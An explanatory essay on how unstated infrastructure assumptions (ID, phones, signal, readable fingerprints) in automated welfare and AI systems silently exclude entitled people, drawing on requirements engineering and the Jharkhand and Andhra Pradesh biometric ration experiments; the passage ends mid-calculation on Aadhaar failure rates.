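# How infrastructure assumptions in AI systems exclude people

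## What infrastructure assumptions are and how they exclude people

An infrastructure assumption is something that a person must have before an automated service, including one that runs on artificial intelligence (AI), works for them, but that its builders do not supply. It may be a document, an entry in a register, a device, a connection, a power supply, a bodily feature that a machine can read, or a helper. For example, a benefit office that checks identity by fingerprint needs claimants whose fingerprints a scanner can read, and a health app needs a charged phone and a signal. Designers often leave these requirements unwritten, perhaps because everyone they know meets them. People who do not meet them lose the service, and the system's records may not show that anything went wrong.

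In an invented case, a government moves its winter fuel payment to an app. Applicants type in their national identity number, receive a six-digit code by text message, enter it within ten minutes and photograph their face. The developers run four thousand test applications, and every valid one ends in a payment. Then a 73-year-old widow applies on a neighbour's phone. She is entitled to the money and her identity card is in order, but the phone number on her file belongs to her son, who works in another town. The code goes to him, and her application lapses after ten minutes, even though every component has worked as designed. The log entry reads "verification not completed by user".

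### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a program is for, has had a precise account of this failure since 1997. In that year Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, which keeps three kinds of statement apart. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on the paper, has the definitions. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. A domain assumption, K, describes the world as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification, S, describes behaviour that programmers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, gives the formula that connects them:

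K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ stands for entailment, so anyone who knows K and S can deduce R without any other fact about the world. The deduction depends on K as much as on S, although nobody builds K. Zave goes further in a summary on her website, writing that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates the deduction with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the control program can only switch a motor and read a sensor. The paper connects the two using facts about the equipment. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. So the program switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor. Suppose that wear lets the car coast for 12 inches instead.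 The car then stops nearly 4 inches too high, even though the program follows its specification exactly.

Real accidents have followed this pattern. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), a set of course slides, describes an airliner that overran a wet runway because its software refused the pilot reverse thrust. The software was built on the assumption that a plane moving along a runway has turning wheels, so it allowed reverse thrust only when sensors detected them, but the wheels were sliding on the wet surface.

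For a public service, K is a claim about everyone the service exists to serve. In the fuel example, R is "every entitled person receives the payment", S is "pay anyone whose number, code and face all check out", and K includes "every entitled person can read her own text messages within ten minutes". K(p) is the claim that all such conditions hold for a person p. The developers can then show that K(p) and S together imply R(p), that p receives the payment. If K(p) is false, they can't guarantee this. The widow might still get her money if the design had an override, a procedure that lets staff serve a person whom the automated check has failed. Without one, R fails for her even though the machine fully meets S. The result is a specification gap, a difference between what a system was specified to do and what its purpose requires.

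The four thousand tests could not have found this gap, because the testers had given every imaginary applicant a phone. Such tests check S only under conditions where K is already true. Formal proof has the same limit. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper on checking proofs about AI systems while those systems run, distinguishes whether a set of assumptions could all be true at once from whether they are true where the system operates. A country in which every adult has an identity card and a phone is possible, so the assumptions are consistent, but finding out whether they hold in an actual country requires evidence from outside the proof.

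Jackson also distinguishes R from K grammatically: R expresses a wish and K states a fact. People can come to treat an infrastructure assumption that began as a wish as a fact. For example, "every citizen has a digital identity" may begin as a ministry's target for 2030, but programmers may receive it as a fact about their users.

Machine learning makes K harder to find. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to systems that learn their behaviour from data. Nobody writes out S in full for these systems, and many assumptions stay implicit in the data. Their example is a simulated car that must brake for pedestrians. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and found scenes in which the car failed to brake properly, including some with small children and some with people crossing from left to right. A system's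 training world consists of the people, records and conditions represented in its data, its tests and its designers' experience. If nobody has checked K against anything else, K describes that training world.

Godfrey and colleagues list three ways to repair a false K, an assumption about the environment that doesn't hold: strengthen the specification, strengthen what is known about the environment, or weaken the requirement. Bennaceur and colleagues add the option of changing the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. A car maker, for example, can reasonably tell drivers not to use a system in extreme fog. A pension office can't exclude people in this way, because the law has already settled who is entitled. Declaring people without phones to be outside the operating conditions would document their exclusion without fixing it.

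### Five kinds of prerequisite

**Documents and registers.** Many services check people against a reference register, the database that holds their identity, work history or eligibility. The person has to be in the register, and their entry has to be correct. About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to 2025 World Bank data reported in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, compared with 850 million in 2021 and more than a billion in 2017. Many are children whose births nobody registered. The number is an estimate from several sources, and the World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* warns that no single recognised measure of legal identity exists. Far more people, 2.9 billion according to UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*, lack a digital ID that works for online transactions.

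Counts of people without ID leave out those whose ID has wrong information on it. Venkateswarlu Kuruva and Chakradhar Buddha, of the research group LibTech India, describe in IDR a seventeen-year-old whose card for Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, had his photograph but another person's name, father's name and date of birth. A college refused him admission. A survey that asked whether he had an ID would presumably have counted him as having one.

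The United Nations' telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share of people online is 93% in high-income countries but 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in towns but 63% in the countryside. Lack of signal is seldom the reason people are offline, since 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Price matters more in the least developed countries, where the median mobile data plan costs 6.1% of national income per head, about five times the global median share.

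Electricity is even easier to leave out of a specification. Godfrey and colleagues use a traffic light as their example and leave out power cuts because these are rare enough to ignore where they teach. They add that in other parts of the world the specification would need a back-up battery to keep the light flashing red in every direction. The same junction, with the same rules of the road, needs a different specification (S) because the domain knowledge (K) differs.

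ITU puts mobile phone ownership among people aged ten and over at 84% worldwide and 57% in low-income countries. Smartphones are less common, and in 2024 had reached 56% of the world's population and 24% of Africa's, according to industry figures in TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. In low- and middle-income countries, about 210 million fewer women than men own a smartphone, according to J-Stories' *810 million women still not using mobile internet*.

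The number of people counted as offline depends heavily on what counts as having a device. GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' association, finds that 4.7 billion people use mobile internet on their own device and 3.1 billion live within coverage but do not use it this way. BusinessDay reports from the same study that about 2 billion of those 3.1 billion have no internet-enabled device at all. Another 300 million have no coverage, which brings GSMA's total offline to 3.4 billion, far above ITU's 2 billion. Two years of growth account for part of the difference, and shared phones account for another part. *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge* notes that 710 million people go online on shared phones, and the 3.4 billion must include them because GSMA's other groups already add up to the whole world population. GSMA's stricter count is the relevant one for a service that sends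 a code to a personal number, since someone like the widow in the example can get online but cannot receive her own messages.

Authentication means checking that people are who they say they are, for instance by matching a fingerprint or a face to a stored record. Systems that use fingerprints or faces assume that a sensor can read a person's body. Worn skin or a faulty scanner can prevent this, so whether a body is readable also depends on the machine and who maintains it. In the village of Bandaveedhi in Andhra Pradesh, Kuruva and Buddha found nearly 400 residents unable to collect subsidised food because the fingerprint device at the ration shop had broken down, though there may have been nothing wrong with the residents' fingers. Local officials had no authority to override the device, and reporting the fault to the state's IT staff took months.

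**Time, literacy and helpers.** The seventeen-year-old's grandmother, who is paid by the day, had to get his card corrected. She spent months travelling to enrolment centres, banks and offices, one of them about 120 kilometres away. The rules allowed her to correct only one field at a time, so each error meant another trip and another day's lost wages. Officials finally asked for a notice in the government gazette, which the family could not afford. The identity database depended on a relative who could give up weekdays to correct errors, a requirement that no specification mentions. Requirements like this are the hardest to count because people seldom simply have or lack them.

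These global figures are a poor guide to any particular service. A welfare programme serves the people most likely to lack the prerequisites, so world averages will usually overstate how many of them can use it. Each added requirement can also exclude more people. Suppose a service needs five things and 95% of entitled people have each of them. If lacking one thing is independent of lacking another, about 77% (0.95⁵) have all five. If the same 5% lack everything, 95% have all five, and if nobody lacks more than one thing, only 75% do. In real populations, the same people probably tend to lack several things. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) describes the digitally excluded as more likely to be poor, less educated, rural, disabled or female, and UN ESCAP names much the same groups for missing ID. This overlap reduces the total number of people excluded, but it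 means that the same people are excluded from one service after another.

### Errors of exclusion and inclusion

An exclusion error occurs when a service refuses or misses a person who is entitled to it, and an inclusion error occurs when it serves someone who is not. The exclusion error rate is the share of entitled people who do not receive the service. A common measure of inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not entitled to it.

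Stricter checks usually reduce inclusion errors but increase exclusion errors. Suppose a list has 1,000 people who are entitled and 100 who are not, and a new identity check removes 80 of the 100 but also 60 of the 1,000. Inclusion errors fall from about 9% of recipients to about 2%, while exclusion errors rise from zero to 6% of the entitled. The ministry sees only 140 fewer recipients and lower spending. To find out how many of the 140 were entitled, someone needs a source of information other than the check itself, which usually means going out and asking people.

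### How exclusion stays silent

Exclusion is silent when the system's own records do not show it as a failure. This happens most simply when a person never reaches the system. Jackson, discussing which events a machine can register, mentions a disgruntled passenger who waits in vain for the lift and walks away. No sensor detects that the passenger has left. Similarly, the system does not record a person who stays at home after hearing that the scanner never works. If 1,000 people are entitled to a service, 700 get as far as the scanner and 693 pass, the dashboard shows a success rate of 99%, but the service reaches only 69% of them.

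In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) expect this kind of absence to worsen as AI systems take over more decisions about credit, insurance and public programmes, because being refused leaves people with fewer verifiable records, which leads to further refusals. The mechanism is plausible, but this is a position paper and they do not measure the effect.

Other people reach the system but fail to get through it, and the log records the failure as their mistake. Kuruva and Buddha write that officials in India's digital welfare schemes tend to treat breakdowns as "citizen non-compliance or incomplete authentication", and that the schemes measure success by authentication rates and completed uploads. They give the example of the rural jobs programme, where each step depends on the one before. If attendance data fail to upload, the work roll stays open, so nobody can calculate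 wages or produce the wage file needed to start payment. A worker who dug all week without a signal then appears in the payment system as a worker with no attendance.

A refusal can also be counted as prevented fraud. Programmes introduce identity checks partly to remove "ghosts", invented or dead people in whose names someone else collects money, so every name removed looks like a success. One man in Kuruva and Buddha's fieldwork lost his job card because he had not met the Aadhaar payment rules, and the jobs database then listed him as dead. He still collected his rations in person every month, under a different database. A count of ghosts based only on the jobs database would have included him. Kuruva and Buddha argue for a different design of welfare, and their cases show that such things happen, but not how often. Measuring the frequency requires something like the randomised experiment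 in the ration shops of Jharkhand, which could compare what entitled households received with and without the check.

### Biased predictions and "algorithmic exclusion"

Most debate about unfair algorithms concerns bias, in which a system makes predictions about people that are systematically worse for some groups. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) cites software that predicts college students' success less accurately for racial minorities. An auditor can find this kind of bias by comparing outputs across groups. But the widow's application produced no judgment of her entitlement, so an auditor would have nothing to compare with other people's results.

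Tucker, an economist at MIT, describes a closely related problem called algorithmic exclusion, which is "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data". It occurs when a model is used. Even after training on past data, the model needs data on a particular person to assess them, and sometimes there are none. Her example is a lender whose approval rates look fair by race and sex, while applicants without credit histories or stable addresses drop out before scoring. She compares this to a satellite navigation system in a tunnel, which has a working map but can't locate the car. The comparison is imperfect because a driver notices the loss at once and gets the signal back at the other end. Tucker wants American bills that refer to "bias, discrimination, and other harms" to name exclusion as well.

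Tucker's concept covers only some infrastructure assumptions. It fits the worker with no formal income record, but not the man in the jobs database, because the system had data about him and returned the output that he was dead. It doesn't fit the fuel example either, since the state had all the information it needed about the widow, but she lacked the phone. Albert and Delano (2022) had already used the term in *Algorithmic Exclusion* to mean leaving a group out of an algorithm's development, on purpose or by oversight. They argue that whether including everyone is the right remedy depends on who benefits from the technology. A woman refused her rations needs the food, and a clerk with a paper list may get it to her sooner than another round of enrolment would.

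Tucker writes that algorithmic exclusion is a structural feature of digital inequality, not a side effect of poor design. That seems half right. Inequality leaves some applicants without five years of payslips, and no designer can supply them. But what happens to those applicants next depends on how the system is designed. Someone decided to give them no answer instead of having a person look at their rent receipts.

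## Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops

In 2016 the government of Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began requiring people to give a fingerprint when they collected their subsidised grain. A lottery decided which areas got the scanners first, so economists could compare areas with the check to similar areas without it and see who lost food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during this reform and the stock-control reform that followed it. In the fingerprint phase, nearly all the increase in people who received nothing came from households whose ration cards had no Aadhaar number attached, although many people had expected weak mobile signals to be the main problem.

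The grain comes through the Public Distribution System, which covers about 800 million Indians and has a long history of theft. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi cite estimates that 80–85% of Jharkhand's grain went missing between 2001 and 2008. By early 2017 the figure had fallen to about 20%. They credit earlier reforms for the drop, such as computerised records, wider coverage and better public knowledge of what each household was due, and argue that many of these reduced exclusion as well as theft.

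Much of the remaining theft was a kind that an identity check can't stop. Dealers often practised *katauti*, taking a cut from a household's ration before handing over the rest. A fingerprint shows that a real cardholder came to the shop, but not how much rice she took home. At most 3% of ration cards were fake, so the scanners had few "ghosts" to catch.

### Collecting a ration before and after the reform

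Under the old system, someone from the household took the ration card to the village's "fair price shop" each month. The dealer handed over the grain and recorded the sale in a paper ledger. The government sent each shop enough grain for every card on its list, whatever the ledger showed.

The reform added several steps:

1. A member of the household enrolled for Aadhaar, giving fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, and received a 12-digit number.
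2. The household had that number linked to its ration card, a step known as seeding.
3. At the shop, the member put a finger on an electronic point-of-sale machine, which checked the print against the Aadhaar record.
4. If the check succeeded, the dealer handed over the grain and the machine stored an electronic record of the sale.

A woman could have a valid ration card, an Aadhaar number and readable fingerprints, and still fail at the third step because nobody had linked that number to her card. Some shops used offline machines. The Wire reported that these worked much like the old register, except that people without Aadhaar could no longer get rations.

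The designers had provided a fallback for failed fingerprint checks, a one-time password sent by text message. It required a phone number that was both reliably available and correctly linked to the ration-card holder's Aadhaar account. Few holders had one, according to *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022), a review of a decade of such reforms. The widow in the fuel-payment example would have failed both the fingerprint check and the fallback.

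### What the experiment measured

The lottery covered 132 sub-districts in ten districts. It assigned 87 to get the machines early, from about August 2016, and 45 to get them late, around May 2017. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them in early 2017 that was too large to be chance could be attributed to the machines.

Muralidharan and his co-authors interviewed a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries more than once. Interviewers asked which goods each household had received, their quantity and quality, how many trips it had made to the shop and how long those trips had taken. The researchers then compared the answers with government records of the grain sent out to measure leakage, the share of the grain's value that goes missing before it reaches households.

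On average, the fingerprint check did not reduce leakage, which stayed at about 20% in both groups. This is not very surprising, because the government still sent every shop its full quota, so a dealer who turned someone away could keep that person's grain. The average value of what households received did not change much either.

The cost of collecting a ration, in time and money, rose by 17%. More trips ended without any grain, presumably because the machine could not confirm the person's identity. The share of people who received nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points. That estimate is only weakly significant (p < 0.1). If the check had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than one time in ten.

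A rise of 2.4 points might look like a small risk that everyone shares. But when the reform began, 23% of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, and among them the share receiving nothing rose by 10 points. Their contribution to the average is

0.23 × 10 = 2.3 percentage points,

which leaves about 0.1 of a point for the other 77% of households. In a sub-district with 10,000 households, that would be around 230 extra unlinked households without rations in a given month, and perhaps ten linked ones. All these numbers have margins of error, so the sum's close fit is partly luck, but the loss plainly fell on one group.

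Six months later, only 5% of households were still unlinked, and for them the rise was 41 points. The same multiplication gives 0.05 × 41, or about 2 points, so these households account for most of the average effect. (They presumably come mostly from the original 23%, so the two contributions should not be added.) This second comparison is less reliable because the check itself may have pushed some people to link their cards. Those still unlinked in areas with scanners may then have been in more difficulty to begin with than those still unlinked elsewhere.

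### A missing link in the records

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, replying to critics on the website Ideas for India, say they looked for worse effects where data connections were weaker, or where the rules required shops to work online, and found none. Before these results came out, the equipment had been the obvious worry. In r.i.c.e.'s *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*, the researcher Nazar Khalid argued that the scheme needed several "undependable technologies" to work at the same time. If so, a remote village with a poor signal should have done worst.

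Connections can still matter. An earlier survey by Drèze, Khera, Somanchi and Khalid, covering 890 households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017, found that people made 1.5 trips a month in villages with online checks and 1.1 in villages with offline ones. But the sample was small, and Muralidharan and colleagues point out that Drèze and colleagues did not report whether the difference was statistically significant. Both findings could be right if a lost signal usually meant coming back another day, though coming back did not help a household whose card had no number on it.

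The specification was, in effect, "give grain to anyone whose fingerprint matches the Aadhaar record linked to the card". Following it could feed every entitled household only if all their cards were linked to Aadhaar records. This domain assumption was false for almost a quarter of households on the first day. The state's own ration records showed which cards were linked, so discovering the problem required no fieldwork.

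People lacked an Aadhaar number, or had one that was not linked, for ordinary reasons. In stories The Quint published from the 2017 fieldwork, Olasi could not walk to an Aadhaar booth, Chander could not get a number because he had no other identity document, and Asha Devi Gozu lost her pension over a typing error on her Aadhaar card. The earlier survey found that 7% of households had no member with Aadhaar, mainly small households of elderly couples or widows living alone. Unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste households.

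Khera (2019) writes that Aadhaar adds new hurdles "at the finishing line", after people have already worked out which schemes exist, shown that they qualify and found the supporting documents. People who have cleared these hurdles can also face them again. Muralidharan and colleagues mention a widow in the neighbouring state of Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card. Most procedures for recovering the number required a registered phone or e-mail address, and she had neither.

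Jharkhand made the fingerprint check compulsory while 23% of beneficiaries were unlinked, and it had no effective override to let them collect their grain. The state had equipped more than 90% of its shops within six months, which would count as a success by most project measures. Some dealers did give grain to people the machine had rejected. They lost nothing by doing so, because the government replaced their stock in full each month. The next reform ended this informal override.

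### Reconciling the grain

In July 2017 the state began using the electronic sales records to decide how much grain to send each dealer, a policy called reconciliation. If a dealer was responsible for 100 kg a month and his machine had recorded sales of only 70 kg, he would get 70 kg the next month, because the other 30 kg should still have been on his shelves.

For the first time, the fingerprint check could save the government money, but it also gave dealers a reason to turn away people whose fingerprints wouldn't scan. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow living alone whose fingerprints are too rough to read. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway. After reconciliation, any rice he gave her without a recorded sale would be deducted from his next delivery.

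The state also applied the rule to past months. In the areas that had received scanners early, the records went back as far as 11 months and showed the average dealer holding more than 77 quintals (7,700 kg) of unsold grain, about a month's supply. The government cut deliveries as if that grain were still in the shop, but many dealers had already sold it on or let it spoil. Some told cardholders that no grain had come that month.

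In the first month of reconciliation, the value of rice and wheat that the government sent out fell by 31%. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 66% of this reduction was a drop in leakage and 34% was a drop in what households received. Over all four months of the policy, the split was 51% to 49%. The probability that a household got no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points, and in July alone about 1.6 million more people went without. The state suspended the policy within four months, after complaints from dealers and cardholders. It brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the researchers had stopped collecting data.

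Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group without it. Instead, they compared the months before and after July 2017. To check for other causes, they also looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the new rule did not apply to, and found no such drop.

### The deleted ration cards

While the fingerprint checks were spreading, Jharkhand was cancelling ration cards. In March 2017 its chief secretary announced that cards without an Aadhaar link would become void on 5 April. That September the government listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements. At different times it gave figures for the number cancelled ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

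As The Wire reported, Muralidharan and his co-authors checked whether the cancelled cards had been fake. Of the 3,901 cards in their sample, the state had cancelled 213. Interviewers looked for the households and found that 26 did not exist, while the other 187, about 88%, were real. Unlinked cards were more likely than linked ones to have been cancelled.

Some of the 187 households, though real, may have been too well off to qualify. Drèze and colleagues think this would apply to only a small minority, because most households in rural Jharkhand are eligible and the state had not used eligibility to choose which cards to cancel. They add that nobody told the cardholders that their cards had been cancelled, or why.

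One of the families was that of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Simdega district who died on 28 September 2017. Activists and neighbours said she had been asking for rice and there was none in the house. The government attributed her death to malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that the government had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

The deletions are a particularly clear case of silent exclusion because they improved the state's statistics. If 77 cards in 100 are linked and the state cancels six of the unlinked ones, the linking rate rises from 77% to 82% even though no one has linked a card. Muralidharan and colleagues report that the rate later passed 98%, and take this as a sign that many of the early problems were temporary. They may be right, but some of the improvement could come from households dropping out of the count. If even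 2% of the 3.3 million households their sample represents remained unlinked, that would be 66,000 households.

### The dispute over "pain without gain"

In 2017, Drèze and his colleagues called the fingerprint check "pain without gain", based on their own survey. The larger experiment confirmed that description of the first phase, and nobody in the later exchange disputes it. The two sides disagree about reconciliation and about how the economists who ran the experiment described it to the public.

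In an article, a newspaper column and a tweet, Muralidharan and his co-authors wrote that leakage had fallen. Their critics objected that readers would take this for a result of the lottery experiment, which showed no such fall. The column also left out that the state abandoned reconciliation within four months. Muralidharan and his co-authors deny intending to mislead, but accept that they should have made clear which results came from the experiment.

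Drèze and colleagues argue that the state had recovered some old stolen grain but had not shown that it could prevent new theft. Dealers facing a shortfall handed out some of the grain they had been holding back. This narrows the gap between deliveries and receipts for a month or two, until the hoard runs out. Drèze told The Wire that crediting reconciliation with less corruption was like shooting out a car's tyres and claiming a bonus for lighter traffic.

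The reply rests on two pieces of evidence that do come from the lottery. First, deliveries fell further in the areas that had received scanners early, where the records showed more unsold grain, as expected if reconciliation caused the drop. Second, a shop licence is worth less to a dealer who expects to steal less, and before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas expected the future bribe for a licence to be 72% lower than dealers elsewhere did.

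It is less clear whether a gentler version would have worked. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that if every shop had started from a recorded stock of zero, leakage would still have fallen, though by less, with no significant harm to households. The lottery had given some shops months of extra recorded stock, so they compare how shops with large and small recorded stocks fared after July, estimate how much harm the recorded stock did, and project what would have happened without it. Drèze and colleagues call this very speculative. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that random assignment is the standard basis for such an estimate if the extra months affected households only through the recorded stock, and that nobody has proposed any other way the extra months could have affected them.

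Dealers with more practice on the machines may have learned more ways around them. A second difficulty is that even the late areas already had two months of recorded stock, so the typical shop in the study never started from zero. The estimate is a good reason to try monthly reconciliation from zero while monitoring who gets food, but it is weak evidence that the policy would be harmless. Both sides agree that the version Jharkhand ran took food from entitled people, and their share of the "savings" was almost half, according to the four-month figures.

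### Andhra Pradesh's Smartcards

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar had already run a similar experiment in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, with much better results. Between 2010 and 2012 the state government introduced biometric Smartcards for paying pensions and wages from the rural jobs programme. The trial covered eight districts with about 20 million rural residents. A lottery put 112 sub-districts in the first wave and 45 in the last, with 139 in between as a buffer, and the researchers carried out nearly 16,000 household surveys.

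Workers on the jobs programme waited 29% less time between doing the work and collecting their pay. Their weekly earnings from the programme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same. Leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points from a base of 30.8%, a reduction of 41%. Leakage in pensions fell by 49% from a base of 6%. About nine in ten recipients preferred the new system, and the researchers found no evidence that it had excluded anyone.

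Andhra Pradesh never made the card a condition of being paid. The same local agent made "manual payments" to people without one, using the old forms of identification. The state also allowed generous overrides for people whose cards did not work. They could, for example, give a fingerprint on paper or have a trusted local official vouch for them. The state had piloted the cards in other districts for four years, and then introduced them slowly.

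Leakage fell by two-fifths in the trial with overrides in place, which is some evidence against the objection that dishonest agents could use them to steal by falsely claiming that the scanner had failed. The researchers' breakdown of the effects, which does not come from the lottery, suggests that leakage fell only among people who had enrolled for cards. Payment became faster and more convenient for everyone in a converted village, which seems to have come from having an agent nearby. By the researchers' estimate, the reduction in leakage from the jobs programme alone was worth nine times what the system cost, so the state could exempt some people from the biometric check, forgo some savings on them, and still save much more than it spent.

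The overrides may not explain the whole difference between the two states, however. Andhra Pradesh paid cash, and its main problem was middlemen who collected wages for invented days of work, which biometric payment is well suited to stop. Jharkhand distributed grain, and its dealers gave people less than they were owed. Andhra Pradesh's smartcards worked offline, whereas most of Jharkhand's checks ran online. Andhra Pradesh also ranked third of 19 states on an index of governance, and Jharkhand ranked 17th. Drèze and colleagues conclude that smartcards are probably the simpler and more reliable technology. Muralidharan and colleagues give more weight to political aims, since Andhra Pradesh set out to improve things for recipients, while Jharkhand, following national policy, set out to save money. Comparing two states isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The best evidence that an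 override would have helped comes from within Jharkhand, where nearly all the extra exclusion in the first phase fell on people whom a clerk with a paper list could have served.

Manual overrides also depend on local officials having the authority to use them. In a 2018–19 survey of Krishna, the richest district in Andhra Pradesh, 2% of beneficiaries said they had lost rations because of technology failures, but village revenue officers could approve transactions by hand, and the survey found that problems were soon resolved. Officials in Bandaveedhi, the Andhra Pradesh village where the fingerprint device broke down, had no such authority.

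### The researchers' advice on safeguards

Muralidharan and colleagues do not recommend abandoning Aadhaar in the ration shops. They see uses for it, such as letting migrant workers collect grain away from home, which requires a live record of what each household has already taken. Their first recommendation is an offline way to authenticate people when the normal check fails, though they warn that backups that depend on technology may not work for the poorest. For a household that always uses the same shop, they suggest that one online check a year may be enough to confirm that its members exist, with the dealer uploading offline records every month. A bad signal or a worn finger could then interfere with one check a year instead of twelve.

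They also want the government to hear about exclusion quickly, and from the people excluded. Call centres could ring thousands of beneficiaries a day with a few questions about whether they had got their benefits, a method that the researchers tried in the state of Telangana and found to improve delivery significantly. Such calls miss anyone without a phone, so the household surveys that they also recommend would have to cover the rest. (Nationwide failure rates, and the later move to face recognition, raise further problems of measurement.)

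For deletions, they would put the burden of proof on the state. Before cancelling a card, officials should ideally visit the household and have electronic records showing that nobody has used the card for at least 12 consecutive months. They specify that the card must be linked to Aadhaar, since an unlinked card may show no use because the machine has been rejecting the cardholder.

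## Aadhaar's failure rate and the move to face recognition

In Jharkhand, most of the households that lost their grain had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card. People whose records are in order can still fail at the scanner. When an MP asked in 2025 how many entitled Indians lose benefits this way, the government gave no figure. Commentators sometimes cite about 20 million failed biometric checks a month. That estimate uses a failure rate from early 2018 and counts attempts, not people, so far fewer people could be left without food or money. The government's main remedy is face recognition, which helps people with worn fingertips but is difficult for many blind people to use alone.

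### From the sensor to the answer

An Aadhaar check compares one person with one stored record. UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), from the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, describes the route. For a fingerprint it goes like this:

1. The person gives her Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a certified scanner. The scanner records the minutiae, the points where the ridges end or fork, along with an image of the finger, and encrypts both.
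2. The organisation that wants the check, such as a state food department, sends the encrypted packet to a licensed intermediary with a secure line to UIDAI's data centre. There were 20 active intermediaries in March 2025.
3. The central database finds the record under that number, compares the prints and returns a signed "Yes" or "No".
4. The intermediary passes the answer back, and the shop or office decides what to do with it.

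Each stage can fail. Age and manual work wear fingerprints down. The stored record can also fall out of date, so UIDAI requires children to renew their biometrics at ages five to seven and again at 15 to 17, and can deactivate the number of a child who doesn't. People who lock their Aadhaar number against misuse need a 16-digit code to unlock it. They can get the code by text message if they still have the phone they registered.

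The scanner may be old or broken, and the shop may have no signal. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, a parliamentary committee found in July 2026 that 99.6% of ration shops had electronic machines but connection problems persisted. The committee asked for a plan for every shop without a network. UIDAI's match rate can't include requests that never reach the data centre, so these failures are probably missing from the official statistics.

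Finally, the server can go down. Biometric Update's *UIDAI defends Aadhaar authentication uptime as system passes 100B transactions* reports that in 2023 a minister defended the system's record by citing 99.15% uptime. At that rate, it would be down for about 74 hours over a full year. He added that other means of authentication were always available, but one-time codes, iris scans and face photographs all go to the same central database. If the whole database is down, only offline methods such as a signed QR code still work.

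### Where the 20 million failures come from

*Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis*, an article on the Indian policy website Policy Circle, reports that about 20.3 million of about 312 million monthly biometric checks fail, or 6.5%.

The 6.5% matches an official figure. In 2018 an MP asked for the failure rate in each year since 2013. The minister's reply, *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, 2018), instead gives the share of transactions in which the biometric matched: 93.8% in 2013, 95.0% in 2014, 90.9% in 2015, 91.1% in 2016, 94.5% in 2017 and 93.5% in the first three months of 2018. The last figure leaves 6.5% unmatched. Since 6.5% of 312 million is 20.3 million, the monthly total appears to have been calculated from this rate rather than counted.

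Policy Circle gives no source for the 312 million, which is hard to reconcile with the 96 million biometric checks a day reported in the same article. At that rate, 312 million would take little more than three days. UIDAI's chairperson gives 96 million as the daily average for all authentications, including those by text-message code. If half of them were biometric and 6.5% of those failed, there would be about 94 million failed attempts a month, over four times the published number of failures. Policy Circle also describes the failure rate as unchanged for more than a decade, but by the ministry's figures it was 5% in 2014 and 9.1% in 2015.

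The same ministerial reply cites a 2012 trial with "accuracy" of 98% for fingerprints and 99% for irises, but it does not define accuracy or describe who took part. Even if the 98% figure is right, two checks in a hundred went wrong in the trial, and the field figure in 2015 was nine in a hundred. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report No. 24 of 2021* found that UIDAI had not penalised its biometric-matching contractor for missing performance targets.

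The ministry responds that a "No" isn't a failed authentication, because it may mean that someone tried to impersonate the cardholder, typed the wrong number or placed a finger badly. This is partly right, since some refusals must be correct. But a cardholder who places her finger badly is still entitled to her rice. The ministry groups her with the impostor, and both receive the same "No".

National averages also mix welfare recipients with bank and telecom customers. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, showed India's Supreme Court a slide with the success rate for government services alone. According to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*, that rate had fallen from 96.4% in 2013 to 88%, while the rate for private services had improved. A year earlier, Pandey had told Scroll.in that fingerprint failures in Rajasthan's ration shops were "much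 higher than expected". So the 6.5% figure probably understates the failure rate among people who must pass the checks to get food, at least in 2018.

### Attempts and people

Policy Circle writes that authentication failures each month "affect more people than the combined population of Delhi and Mumbai". This comparison treats each failed attempt as a different person. But someone who fails twice and passes on the third try accounts for two failures and still receives her grain.

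Suppose each attempt fails with probability 0.065, and that one failure has no bearing on the next. The probability of failing three times in a row is

0.065 × 0.065 × 0.065 ≈ 0.00027,

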